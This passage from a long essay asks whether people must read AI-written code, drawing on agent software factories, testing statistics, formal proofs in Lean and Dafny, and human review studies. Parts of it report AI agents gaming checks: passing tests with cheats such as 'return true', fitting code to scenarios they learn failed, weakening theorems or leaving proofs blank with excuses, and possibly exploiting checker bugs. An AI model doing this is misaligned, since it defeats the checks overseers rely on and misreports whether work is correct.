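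4. It often merges the pull request itself, and asks a person only when the decision needs human judgment.

Codex can also try out the product. Each change gets its own running copy of the application, which Codex operates through a browser, looking at the page before and after each action. It can also search the copy's logs and timing data, so an engineer can ask it to make sure the application starts in under 800 milliseconds. When fixing a reported bug, Codex can record a video of the failure, make the repair and record a second video of the application working.

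Over five months the team merged about 1,500 pull requests and ended up with around a million lines, including tests and documentation. The team grew from three engineers to seven during that time. Even with seven engineers throughout, each would have had to read about 1,300 lines every working day to cover the finished codebase once, not counting lines that Codex later replaced. Lopopolo estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken ten times as long.

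The team lets most changes through quickly. When a test fails only some of the time, engineers often run it again instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", though he admits that this approach would be irresponsible on a project where agents produced less. But the harm from a mistake also depends on what the software does. Hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers used this product, and they could presumably tolerate a broken feature for a few days. A correction is less useful after a program has sent thousands of customers the wrong bill.

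Lopopolo writes that the product "ships, deploys, breaks, and gets fixed", but doesn't say how often it breaks. In *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks writes that the measures he describes all aim to keep the code well organized and easy to maintain. She finds no account of how the team checked that the product did what it was supposed to do. The videos and browser checks partly answer this, but Lopopolo doesn't say how many faults these revealed.

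### Fault counts from a two-person factory

The most useful later figures come from Twill, a company with two engineers. Agents write most of its code, and automatic checks determine which changes are accepted. Cate (2026), in *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory*, reports that merged pull requests rose from 31 in April to 931 in November. Hotfixes, which are urgent changes to software that customers are already using, fell from eight in August to four in November. Seven of the August hotfixes repaired defects. In November only one did, and the other three were urgent business changes.

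One urgent repair in a month with 931 merged changes is a good result. But the count leaves out faults that nobody noticed and faults that could wait for an ordinary release, and Twill has no comparison team that reads all its code.

The checks took a lot of work. In an earlier post, *Is the software factory working?*, Cate (2026) divides the merged changes by purpose. Between April and September, the total number of changes rose 24-fold, while the share that added new features fell from 66 to 16 percent. The share that were "guardrails", changes that add or tighten checks, rose from 12 to 36 percent. Feature changes therefore rose about sixfold and guardrail changes about 72-fold. Twill also spends more on running its automatic checks than on AI. Even so, two people could never have read that many changes carefully.

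Steve Yegge, an engineer who runs an online game with a software factory, had more trouble. About a dozen people work with Yegge's factory, and only a few hundred play the game regularly. Martin Fowler's *Fragments* (2026), a series of notes by a well-known writer on software, quotes Yegge's warning from November that "everything starts breaking around you" unless people slow the AI to human speed. Fowler agrees there is a case for limiting agents to a speed at which people can still govern them. Yegge's complaint is compatible with Twill's figures, because players may object to changes that contain no bugs.

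### Martin's constraints and what he withdrew

The best-known defense of leaving code unread came from Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write readable code. In a post on July 23, 2026, which Seemann quotes, Martin said that he no longer read any of his agents' code, because not reading it was the only way to benefit from their productivity. Instead, he surrounded the agents with "extreme constraints" and had very high confidence in code that satisfied them all.

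Huxiu's *开发者是否应阅读AI生成代码？* (2026) reports that Martin still checks the software by examining the main acceptance procedures, which determine whether the finished program does its job. It contrasts him with Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, who had posted "I read the code" 20 days earlier. Kindel, whose software career began in 1981, sides with Martin in *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026).

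Test coverage, one of Martin's constraints, measures how much of the code runs during the tests. The shop's two tests, with orders of 150 and 50, make the program both give and refuse the discount, so they reach full coverage even though neither uses an order of exactly 100.

Mutation testing does better here. A tool makes a small deliberate change to the program, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and runs the tests again. If they still pass, they don't distinguish between the two versions. Both of the shop's tests still pass, so the tool reports a gap, and an agent can fill it with a test for an order of exactly 100. But the agent has to specify the expected price in that test. If it takes the price from its own code, the test will pass even if the price is wrong. So mutation testing can reveal the question of whether an order of exactly 100 gets the discount, but only the owner can answer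 it.

Martin kept changing his methods. In a post from August 19, he said that he "barely" looks at the code, but that controlling the agents takes all his engineering skill (quoted in Goldsmith, 2026, *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*). A few days later he described having one agent look for problems in the running program, a second fix them and a third audit the fixes.

In September, Martin said he no longer needed his harness, the programmers' term for the tools and rules around an agent, because agents had improved so much while he was building it. In the same post, quoted in Fowler's *Fragments* of September 16, he adds that people may not need "*any* but the most liberal of harnesses". Seemann refers to this post when he says that Martin walked back his use of a harness. Martin was retracting his view that agents need strict constraints, but in the quoted passage he doesn't say that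 he had gone back to reading code or that unread code had caused him problems.

This still weakens his original argument. In July, the constraints were his reason for trusting code he hadn't read. Without most of them, his trust depends on the agents being good enough, and he has published little that would let others judge whether they are. Fowler calls his posts "frustratingly light on detail".

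Other programmers kept their constraints. In *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, Bouchery (2026) has an agent derive tests from a specification before it writes any code. The agent first describes the tests in ordinary language, including as many unusual cases as it can find, then turns them into a script that queries the finished application directly. No language model judges the answers, so a model can't invent a passing result, though Bouchery accepts that the result is "only as good as the test". He also has automatic rules that keep the code readable in case someone has to read it.

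### What an AI reviewer adds

Tests run the program, while an AI reviewer reads the code much as a person would. The programmer Osmani used to advise people to review every generated line. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), he says that every change still needs some review, but that agents can do most of it, with people joining in on sensitive changes.

At Anthropic, Claude checks proposed changes to the company's codebase for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. The company tested the tool on past changes and found that automatically reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, before they reached users. Anthropic notes that very good engineers had written that code and missed those mistakes.

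The result is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer, but much weaker evidence for removing human ones. Every bug in the sample had already got past the checks in use at the time, presumably including a colleague's review. Let C mean that Claude catches a bug and H that the earlier checks catch it. The study estimates

P(C | not H) ≈ 1/3,

the chance that Claude catches a bug that the earlier checks missed. Someone who wants to replace those checks also needs to know P(C | H), how often Claude catches the bugs that they did catch.

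Suppose the earlier checks stop 60 bugs out of 100. Claude would catch about 13 of the other 40, so using both would leave 27. If Claude also caught 50 of the 60, Claude alone would miss 37 bugs, slightly fewer than the 40 that the earlier checks missed. If it caught only 30 of the 60, it would miss 57. These numbers are invented, but both cases are consistent with Anthropic's result. A trial in which people and Claude separately review the same new changes could show which case is closer to the truth. The trial would also have to count false alarms, since engineers may ignore reviewers who raise too many.

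Well-organized code also helps AI reviewers. In an experiment that Fowler describes in his November notes, Marcus Borg had teams of five agents review and fix 465 pull requests from 246 open-source projects. Costs differed by 22 to 35 percent between typical healthy and unhealthy code, as rated by the code-analysis company CodeScene.

### A port with the old program as oracle

Tests are most convincing when an older program already does the job, as when a program is ported to another language or system. The old program can then serve as the oracle, the standard for judging whether the new program's output is correct. Differential testing runs both programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs, as it does with two compilers.

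This removes much of the trouble with vague requests. If the shop moves its checkout from Python to Rust, an agent can give both versions an order of exactly 100. Nobody has to work out what the owner meant by "over 100", because the new version should charge the same amount as the old one. The agent can also replay years of real orders, including combinations that no tester would have thought of.

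Andreas Kling, who founded the Ladybird web browser, described such a port in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (2026). He used Claude Code and Codex to move part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. This part turns a website's JavaScript into bytecode. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took about two weeks, but Kling would have expected it to take months by hand. He required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output, and the new version did no worse on any of more than 65,000 tests. He also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script that ran.

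Kling acknowledged that the port had weaknesses. The Rust code reads like translated C++ because it copies many of the old version's habits to match its output. He put compatibility ahead of correctness at this stage, so any mistake in the old version that affected its output would have carried over. Kling also supervised the agents throughout, deciding what to translate and directing the work with hundreds of small prompts. Afterwards, he had several models look for mistakes.

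Even with these weaknesses, testers of a port have a correct answer for almost any input, which testers of most new software lack. StrongDM used the same idea when it required its copy of Slack to work with Slack's own client libraries. StrongDM's main product had no older version to match, so the company had to rely on the scenarios and the judging model for the answers.

### What 3,000 clean runs establish

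A long series of successful tests puts a limit on how often a program fails. Let *p* be the chance that a single run fails. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a team sees 3,000 runs without a failure. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this, set the chance of such a clean record to 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

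After 3,000 runs without a failure, a team can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. If the rate were higher, fewer than one team in 20 would get that result. After *n* runs without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

StrongDM's factory can run thousands of scenarios an hour, so it could collect this much evidence in a morning. Very low failure rates take far longer to establish. Lee Pike's standard for anything that replaces a compiler is fewer than one error in a billion. Showing that a system meets it would take about three billion clean runs, or about 114 years at 3,000 an hour. The software in a car's brakes might need a standard like this, though a shop's software doesn't need anything close to it.

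The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs are 100 scenarios repeated 30 times each, and the program always handles a given scenario the same way. The team then has only 100 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 3 percent. Repetition is still useful for a product that contains a language model, because its behavior can change between runs.

Most importantly, the tests must resemble real use. Suppose the shop charges the wrong price for orders of exactly 100, and one order in 10,000 is for that amount. A random sample of 3,000 orders will probably miss the error, since it has a 74 percent chance of containing no such order. The result is still accurate, because a failure rate of 0.01 percent is below 0.1 percent. Then the shop starts selling a gift box for 100, and soon a tenth of its customers buy only that. The failure rate jumps to 10 percent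 although nobody has changed the code. Attackers cause the same problem on purpose by looking for inputs that nobody tried. A machine-checked proof could cover those inputs too.

Finally, someone or something has to recognize a failure. If the judge wrongly accepts a share *m* of the bad runs, then 3,000 runs without a reported failure show only that

p(1 − m) < 0.001.

A judge that misses half of the failures doubles the limit to 0.2 percent, and one that misses 90 percent of them raises it to 1 percent. If the judge makes the same mistake as the program every time, *m* is 1, and even a million clean runs put no limit on *p*.

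The evidence also applies only to the version that the team tested. Twill merged about 31 changes a day in November. Most presumably left most of the program unchanged, but a team that changes its software that often has to keep repeating the tests.

### Cheating and shared mistakes

When one model writes both the program and its tests, it can easily make the same mistake in both. A model that reads "over 100" as including 100 may write `>=` in the program and expect the discounted price of 90 in the test. An article from November 11 on Fowler's *Recent Changes* page (2026) calls automated testing "problematic" partly for this reason. Adding another agent as a reviewer helps only if that agent is likely to read the request differently.

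Using models from several companies should help somewhat, but there is no evidence so far that they fail independently. The three leading models that translated Evan Sultanik's C function into Python all gave the same answer and overlooked the same difference. The older experiment on separately written programs found that people have this problem too.

Models may also be poor judges of their own work. Researchers have often found that language models, when grading answers, tend to favor their own over equally good ones by people or other models. This is a reason to worry about OpenAI's loop, in which Codex reviews its own changes first and other agents must approve them before they go in. Judging code is different from grading written answers, though, because a reviewer can run the program and see it fail. Scripts like Bouchery's avoid this bias because they compare an answer with the expected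 one.

Cheating is harder to deal with because an agent may learn it from other agents. Codex copied bad patterns already in the OpenAI team's code, and a shortcut that passes the tests could spread the same way.

This matters for any factory in which agents can see one another's work. A reviewer that blocks an attempt to pass a test with `return true` keeps it out of the product, but other agents may still read the attempt in the project's history and copy the idea. The OpenAI team has agents regularly search the codebase for bad patterns and repair them, but this deals only with cheats that an agent recognizes. Another precaution is to start each agent afresh, without showing it the rejected attempts, though how well that would work in a real factory is an open question.

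StrongDM's answer was to hide the scenarios, which is a good one because an agent can't write code to fit a check it has never seen. But the protection weakens if the agent learns after every attempt which scenarios failed. It can then adjust the program until they pass, and after enough attempts the program may fit only those scenarios. Teams can guard against this by holding some scenarios back until the end and replacing them once an agent has seen the results.

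Hidden scenarios also help with shared mistakes if the person who wants the program writes some of them. On Lopopolo's team, people similarly turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the results. The shop owner could write that a customer with an order of exactly 100 pays 90. That scenario would catch the wrong `>` without anyone reading the code, but the owner would first have to think of the case or have an agent that asks about it.

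## The view that only proof makes reading unnecessary

On the most demanding view of review, people can safely stop reading a program only when it comes with a proof. A proof covers every possible order, including an order of exactly 100, which a set of scenarios would miss if nobody thought to include it.

### A proof about every order

The method needs a formal specification, a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker such as Lean accepts the proof only if every step is valid. As with translation validation, it doesn't matter who wrote the program or how many attempts it took.

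Suppose the shop counts money in whole cents, so that 100 becomes 10,000. For every whole number *t* from 0 up, the specification of the discount could be

price(t) = ⌊9t/10⌋ if t > 10,000, and price(t) = t otherwise,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Writing this settles a question that the owner's sentence left open. An order of 101.01 costs 90.90, because 90.909 rounds down.

A proof would treat the two cases separately. It would have to show that the program computes ⌊9t/10⌋ for totals above 10,000 and returns *t* unchanged for all other totals. If the program used `>=`, the second part would fail at 10,000, because the program would charge 9,000 instead of the 10,000 the specification requires.

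Trying to prove a program correct can also expose errors that no shop owner would test for. Suppose the program stores amounts in cents as 32-bit numbers, which go up to 2,147,483,647, and multiplies by 9 before dividing by 10. The product is too large for any order of 2,386,092.95 or more. An agent that tried to prove this program correct would be unable to finish the proof, and would have to use a larger number type or ask for a specification that limits the size of an order.

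The proof covers only what is in the specification. It doesn't show that the owner meant "over 100" literally, that *t* leaves out shipping, that the checkout page uses this function, or that the function runs quickly.

### A compiler its developer did not read

Such proofs used to take experts years. The first version of CompCert took about two person-years, according to *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026). Martin Rinard, a computer scientist at MIT, had Claude Code write a verified compiler called Axon in 34 days. Axon translates a small Fortran-inspired language into ARM assembly code. Claude wrote both the compiler and its proofs in Lean, and 30,997 of the 38,188 lines state and prove theorems. Rinard supervised the work but relied on the proofs for correctness instead of reading the verified code.

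The comparison with CompCert makes Axon look better than it should. C is a far more complicated language, and Rinard notes that Claude had almost certainly seen earlier verified compilers in training.

Axon's central theorem is semantic preservation. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it, so another theorem guarantees that Axon produces assembly code for every well-formed source program.

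When one of Axon's optimizations changes a program, it also produces a certificate, a list of facts meant to show that the new version behaves like the old one. A verified checker of about 1,000 lines examines the certificate, and the compiler discards the change if the check fails. Claude did not prove the optimizations themselves correct in general. One early optimization wrongly assumed that a variable set to a constant inside a loop keeps that value throughout the loop. The checker rejected the change for a loop that gave the same variable several values, but the optimization still worked for the many loops where the assumption holds. Because the checker examines each change, Claude could replace the method for assigning registers within minutes, without changing any proof. Some programs then ran up to 1.85 times as fast, and Rinard looked at neither the old code nor the new.

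The proofs found bugs that tests could easily have missed. For example, the compiler produced no code for copying one floating-point variable to another when the first was in memory and the second in a register. The proof failed until Claude added the missing case.

Several parts of Axon have no proof:

- the definition of what source programs mean, about 200 lines
- the model of the ARM processor, about 500 lines
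- the parser, which reads the source text, about 650 lines
- the printer, which writes out the assembly code, about 580 lines

Rinard scanned these parts and found them broadly plausible but did not audit them rigorously. They belong to Axon's trusted base, along with Lean, the assembler, the operating system and the hardware.

An error in the trusted base can survive a valid proof. The compiler stored values in a register called x18, which macOS reserves for itself on ARM computers. Claude's model described the hardware, which allows the use of x18, so a proof could have succeeded despite the bug. A test caught the bug when a program compiled with Axon gave different results from a reference version. Claude then added a check that stops the compiler from using x18 and two other reserved registers.

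Another remaining mismatch is in rounding. ARM processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single instruction that rounds only once, at the end. Axon's model rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. On a computer that kept only three digits, the real instruction would compute 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 as 0.0001, while the model would give 0 because it first rounds 1.0201 to 1.02. The difference is usually tiny, but Axon's proof is about a machine that rounds differently from the one that runs the program.

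Rinard also reports that when a proof was difficult, Claude sometimes weakened the theorem, added assumptions to it, or left part of the proof blank and explained why that was acceptable. Lean reports blanks, but it will accept a complete proof of a weaker theorem. Anyone who wants to rely on Axon without reading its code therefore still has to read the statements of its main theorems.

### Programs made only of specifications

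Simon Henniger and two colleagues at Harvard took the idea further by designing a language in which people write specifications and never any executable code. In an example from *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026), the whole program for finding the largest number in a list consists of two conditions, that the result *r* must be in the list and that no number in the list may be greater than *r*. A language model has to write the code and prove that the code meets these conditions.

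The model also has to prove that the specification leaves it no choice. Let pre(x) mean that *x* is an allowed input, and q(x, o) that the specification permits output *o* for it. The model must show that

for all x, o₁ and o₂, if pre(x), q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂), then o₁ = o₂.

It must also prove that every allowed input has some permitted output, so a specification that contradicts itself fails. Once both proofs succeed, any two correct implementations give the same results. Henniger and colleagues conclude that people almost never need to read the generated code and can regenerate it from the specification at any time.

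The requirement would catch one gap in the shop owner's request, "Orders over 100 get 10 percent off," which doesn't set a price for other orders. If the specification contained only this rule, any price for an order of 50 would satisfy it, and the proof would fail. But the requirement would not catch a wrong choice between `>` and `>=`, because each determines a single price for an order of 100.

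Djinnlang relies on Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against formal specifications. A conventional program translates the Djinnlang specification into a list of things to prove. It regenerates this list before each check, so the model can't make the task easier by changing the list. It also searches the model's work for commands that make Dafny accept a statement without proof.

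Henniger and colleagues tried this on a Sudoku solver, a data compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both completed all 256 required proofs and implementations. GPT-6 Astra also implemented Djinnlang's own translator from a 4,088-line specification, using 1.4 billion tokens worth an estimated $1,950. While still drafting that specification, the researchers found four mistakes in it because some proofs turned out to be impossible.

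The guarantee does not cover speed or memory. In its first attempt, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verified compressor that crashed on every performance workload and a verified Sudoku solver that ran on hard puzzles for 15 minutes without finishing. Claude's first solver solved the same puzzles in 0.65 seconds, but Claude took hours to write the three programs, at a cost of about $360, compared with about $16 for GPT-6 Astra. A second round of work fixed the crashes and timeouts.

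A proof that a program's output is correct doesn't guarantee that the program will run within time and memory limits. The system in *AxDafny* (2026) produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest tasks, but only 6 passed the contest's own tests. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. A team that replaced its tests with proofs of correct output would have accepted all 52.

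### How often models succeed

Published success rates vary widely, partly because the benchmarks test different tasks. In DafnyBench, models get 782 programs with their specifications and only have to fill in the missing proof hints. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 68 percent when the benchmark came out, and that a later study solved about 89 percent with its best single model and 96 percent with all its models combined. In the larger Vericoding benchmark, models get more than 12,000 specifications without programs and have to write both the code and the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports a 27 percent success rate on Vericoding's Lean tasks at release.

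These rates are probably out of date. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) recounts that in September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days and which runs to 13 million lines of Lean. Recent models also achieved the perfect scores in Djinnlang, but on only four programs, which the language's designers chose.

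Newer benchmarks are closer to ordinary software. *Vero* (2026) contains 43 tasks based on real projects with several connected parts, and models must write both the code and the proofs. Existing software adds a difficulty because someone must first translate it into the prover's language. *AutoSpec* (2026) warns that a language model may change the program's meaning during translation, in which case the proof is about a different program. Its own pipeline instead uses fixed rules to translate Rust into Lean.

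### Seventeen million lines that nobody read

The largest example so far of people relying on an AI's work without reading it comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

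The mathematicians and programmers who maintain Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the files without errors and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. He also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions.

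The checkers could not confirm that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. For that, people had to rely on Mathlib's formal statement, which specialists had already examined carefully. Two tools then confirmed that Alpöge's files prove exactly this statement. In words, it is:

For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½.

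The condition about 1 is there because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and the function ζ has no value at 1. Mathlib's definition gives it an arbitrary value there, about −0.977. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that the first version of the statement lacked this condition, and that two mathematicians pointed out the omission. It turned out to be harmless because the arbitrary value isn't 0. If it had been, 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would have been false whatever the truth about prime numbers.

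Alpöge's release also proves a version of the hypothesis for a larger family of functions. Mathlib had no statement of that version, so people had to examine the one in the release. That statement covers numbers whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. According to Artificial Wasteland, allowing 0 would make the statement false by including zeros that break the rule. The choice between `<` and `<=` therefore matters here, as the choice between `>` and `>=` does in the shop.

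In all, people needed to read about twenty lines, plus the library definitions behind them. This is strong evidence that people can rely on a huge unread proof, but weaker evidence about software. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis existed before the proof, and experts had had time to find flaws in that statement, but a specification for a new program usually has neither advantage.

Even in mathematics, the weak point is often the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 290 mathematics papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader told only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

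### Errors in the checker

A proof is only as trustworthy as the program that checks it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the small part that checks proofs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after they received a minimal example of the bug.

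An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the false proof. Lawrence Paulson, who works on proof assistants, sees this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which a second checker caught an error that the first had missed. De Moura, Lean's creator, points out that the false proof relied on a different bug in each checker, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. People who use a second checker therefore have to keep it up to date.

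Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their own correctness. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker but assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler used for con-leche could still make it accept a false proof. The developers therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, so that a false proof would get past both versions only if a second, unrelated compiler failed too.

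An agent could in theory exploit such a bug to avoid writing a real proof, which would be the most damaging form of reward hacking. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked. With several checkers available, some of them verified, an error in the specification now seems a much greater danger than an error in the checker.

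### When the specification is wrong

The main objection to relying on proof is that people can specify the wrong thing. Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research gives an example. If someone asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, they may want to keep one 2, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Or they may want to drop every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Lahiri argues that only the user can decide which is right. A model could write a formal specification for either reading and prove a program correct against it.

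Attempting a proof can reveal some bad specifications. If a specification contradicts itself, no program can satisfy it, so the proof fails. Proofs of false theorems fail too. Xena shows a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. An expert could spot this error by reading, but anyone who tried to prove the statement would also run into trouble.

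A specification that is too weak causes more harm, because the proof still succeeds. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would meet both conditions and count as correct. The specification should also have required every element that is in both lists to appear in the result.

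An automatic check had found this flaw. The check starts with an example whose correct answer is known, such as 2, 3 for the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4. It then changes the answer and tests whether the specification rejects the change. If the specification also allows an empty result for these lists, it is too weak. This is much like mutation testing, but the tool alters the answers instead of the program. It still needs correct examples from someone who knows what the program is for. Djinnlang's uniqueness proof would have rejected this specification without any examples, because the specification permits more than one result for the same two lists.

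In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a theoretical reason to doubt that machines could take over the rest of this job as they improve. They argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do in every case. The result applies to methods that would always work, so a model could still be right about most ordinary requests. For the shop, the practical obstacle is simpler, because only the owner knows what "over 100" means.

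A model can at least produce useful questions for the user. Lahiri and colleagues built TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs that give different outputs. It then shows the user a possible test, and the user says whether the expected result is right. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, for example, the test might be that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder drops the candidates that keep duplicates.

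In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgments about AI-written code from 40 to 84 percent. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. The developers also judged individual examples instead of reading a formal specification, so the result is better evidence for asking good questions than for relying on proof.

A tool like TiCoder could ask the shop owner whether an order of exactly 100 should cost 100 or 90. But it would find that case only if the candidate programs did not all use the same boundary.

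An answer from the owner could also go straight into the specification, where it would test the rest of the specification as well as the program. Henniger and colleagues recommend stating the same requirement in several ways, because any conflict between them will make the proof fail. If the owner adds that an order of 100 costs 90, this contradicts the rule with `>`, and no program can satisfy both.

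### Whether a specification is easier to read than code

The case for reading specifications instead of code is strongest when the specification is much shorter than the code. The twenty-line Riemann statement is an extreme example. The discount's specification and program hardly differ, since each is one line long and contains the same `>`. A reviewer who overlooks the boundary in one would probably overlook it in the other.

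The Djinnlang programs fall in between. Their three specifications have 317 lines in total, while GPT-6 Astra's first implementations have 335, not counting proofs, so reading only the specifications would have saved a reviewer very little. Claude's optimized versions have 2,433 lines, about eight times as many as the specifications. The saving is greatest for complicated code that has to be fast, because the specification stays the same however much the code grows.

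Even a short statement may depend on many definitions, which someone also has to check. Xena gives the example of a recent formal proof that classifies the finite simple groups, a large family of mathematical objects. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Specifications also take some skill to read. In Djinnlang, lines that look like steps in a program are conditions that must all hold at once, which Henniger and colleagues admit can confuse programmers. The experts who misjudged the specification for common elements had only two short lines to read. An ordinary programmer might well have found it easier to notice that a program always returned an empty list than to find the flaw in those two lines.

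Even when specifications are easier to read, people still have to read a precise formal text and notice whether it contains `>` or `>=`. Henniger and colleagues say that the difference between a specification language and a programming language becomes "essentially meaningless" in their system. Djinnlang programs are then the new source code, and the language model replaces the compiler.

### Software that resists specification

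Proof works best where people already agree on what a program should do. In the 3DGen project, which Lahiri also describes, AI agents turned the published standards for 20 network data formats into formal specifications. An existing tool then generated provably correct programs that read those formats. Compilers, calculations and data compression are similar, because people can specify the right output precisely without describing how to produce it.

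Much everyday software is harder to specify. Lahiri asks what a specification would mean for a machine-learning system, or for code that responds to events in no fixed order. Most programming changes existing software, so the specification has to cover both the new behavior and everything that should stay the same. Djinnlang cannot yet describe programs that do several things at once with shared data, and *Vero* leaves such programs out too. Djinnlang also doesn't cover running time, so it can't rule out the timing leaks that worry cryptographers.

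Other requirements depend on people or on other companies' systems. Nobody can write a formula for whether a marketing website looks good enough. The shop can specify what its checkout should do when a payment company confirms a payment, but it can't prove that the payment company's system will behave as documented.

Defenders of proof could reply that a partial guarantee is still worth having. For instance, a team could prove that an order's total is never negative without specifying every detail of the checkout. The proof would rule out that error for every possible input, which no number of tests can do. But a program that charges everyone nothing would also meet this specification, so the proof would not justify leaving the code unread.

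The claim that *only* proof makes reading unnecessary is harder to defend. Programmers stopped reading the output of ordinary compilers without proof that the compilers were correct, although a new program lacks a compiler's long record of use. Still, for a small shop, a few thousand realistic tests may make serious errors rare enough, and a customer who pays the wrong price can get a refund. Proof matters most where one rare input could do great damage, as in cryptography or the software that controls a car's brakes. A shop that required proof for all its code could prove its pricing rules correct today, but its staff would still have to read most of the rest.

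## What human reviewers catch, and when reading is worth its cost

When nobody can prove code correct, people usually fall back on reading it, but readers miss faults too. The case for human review depends on how many faults readers find that tests and AI reviewers would have missed.

### How many faults readers find

The clearest evidence comes from experiments on programs with known faults. In one, published in 1987, Victor Basili and Richard Selby had 32 professional programmers look for faults in small programs by reading them, by testing them against their specifications, or by writing tests that ran every statement. They found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing, and more per hour. Reading worked best for mistakes in how the parts of a program fit together. Testing against the specification worked better for mistakes that send a program down the wrong path, such as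 a `>` that should be `>=` and so mishandles an order of exactly 100. Testers who use that method deliberately try values at the edge of each rule.

Security flaws are harder to spot. In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, the average developer found about a third, and more experienced developers did not reliably find more.

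People also find fewer defects when they read quickly. In 2006 SmartBear, which sells code review tools, studied 2,500 reviews at the network company Cisco. It recommended reading at most 400 lines at a time, and fewer than 300 an hour for the best results. The study was not an experiment, and nobody knew how many defects the code contained. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarizes older research that fits this advice. Reviewers have limited attention, and how many defects they find depends on how large and how scattered a change is.

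An OpenAI team used Codex to write its product. At 300 lines an hour, each engineer would have had to read for more than four hours every working day for the team to read all the code once.

All these reviewers were reading code written by people, and AI may make mistakes that are harder to see. ITPro reports that 61 percent of the developers in Sonar's survey agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. The survey recorded opinions. A direct test would give reviewers AI-written changes with known faults and count how many they find, as Edmundson and colleagues did with the web application.

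### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

The evidence is better on whether reviewers object to AI-written code that has passed its tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR told them to review as they normally would, except that they could ignore missing tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

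Some of their objections were about style, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. By reading the code, they also found more serious faults that the tests had missed. A patch could pass every test without solving the reported problem, or it could solve the problem but break something else. With the newer models, more of the remaining objections concerned quality, though GPT-5 did much worse on quality than Anthropic's models.

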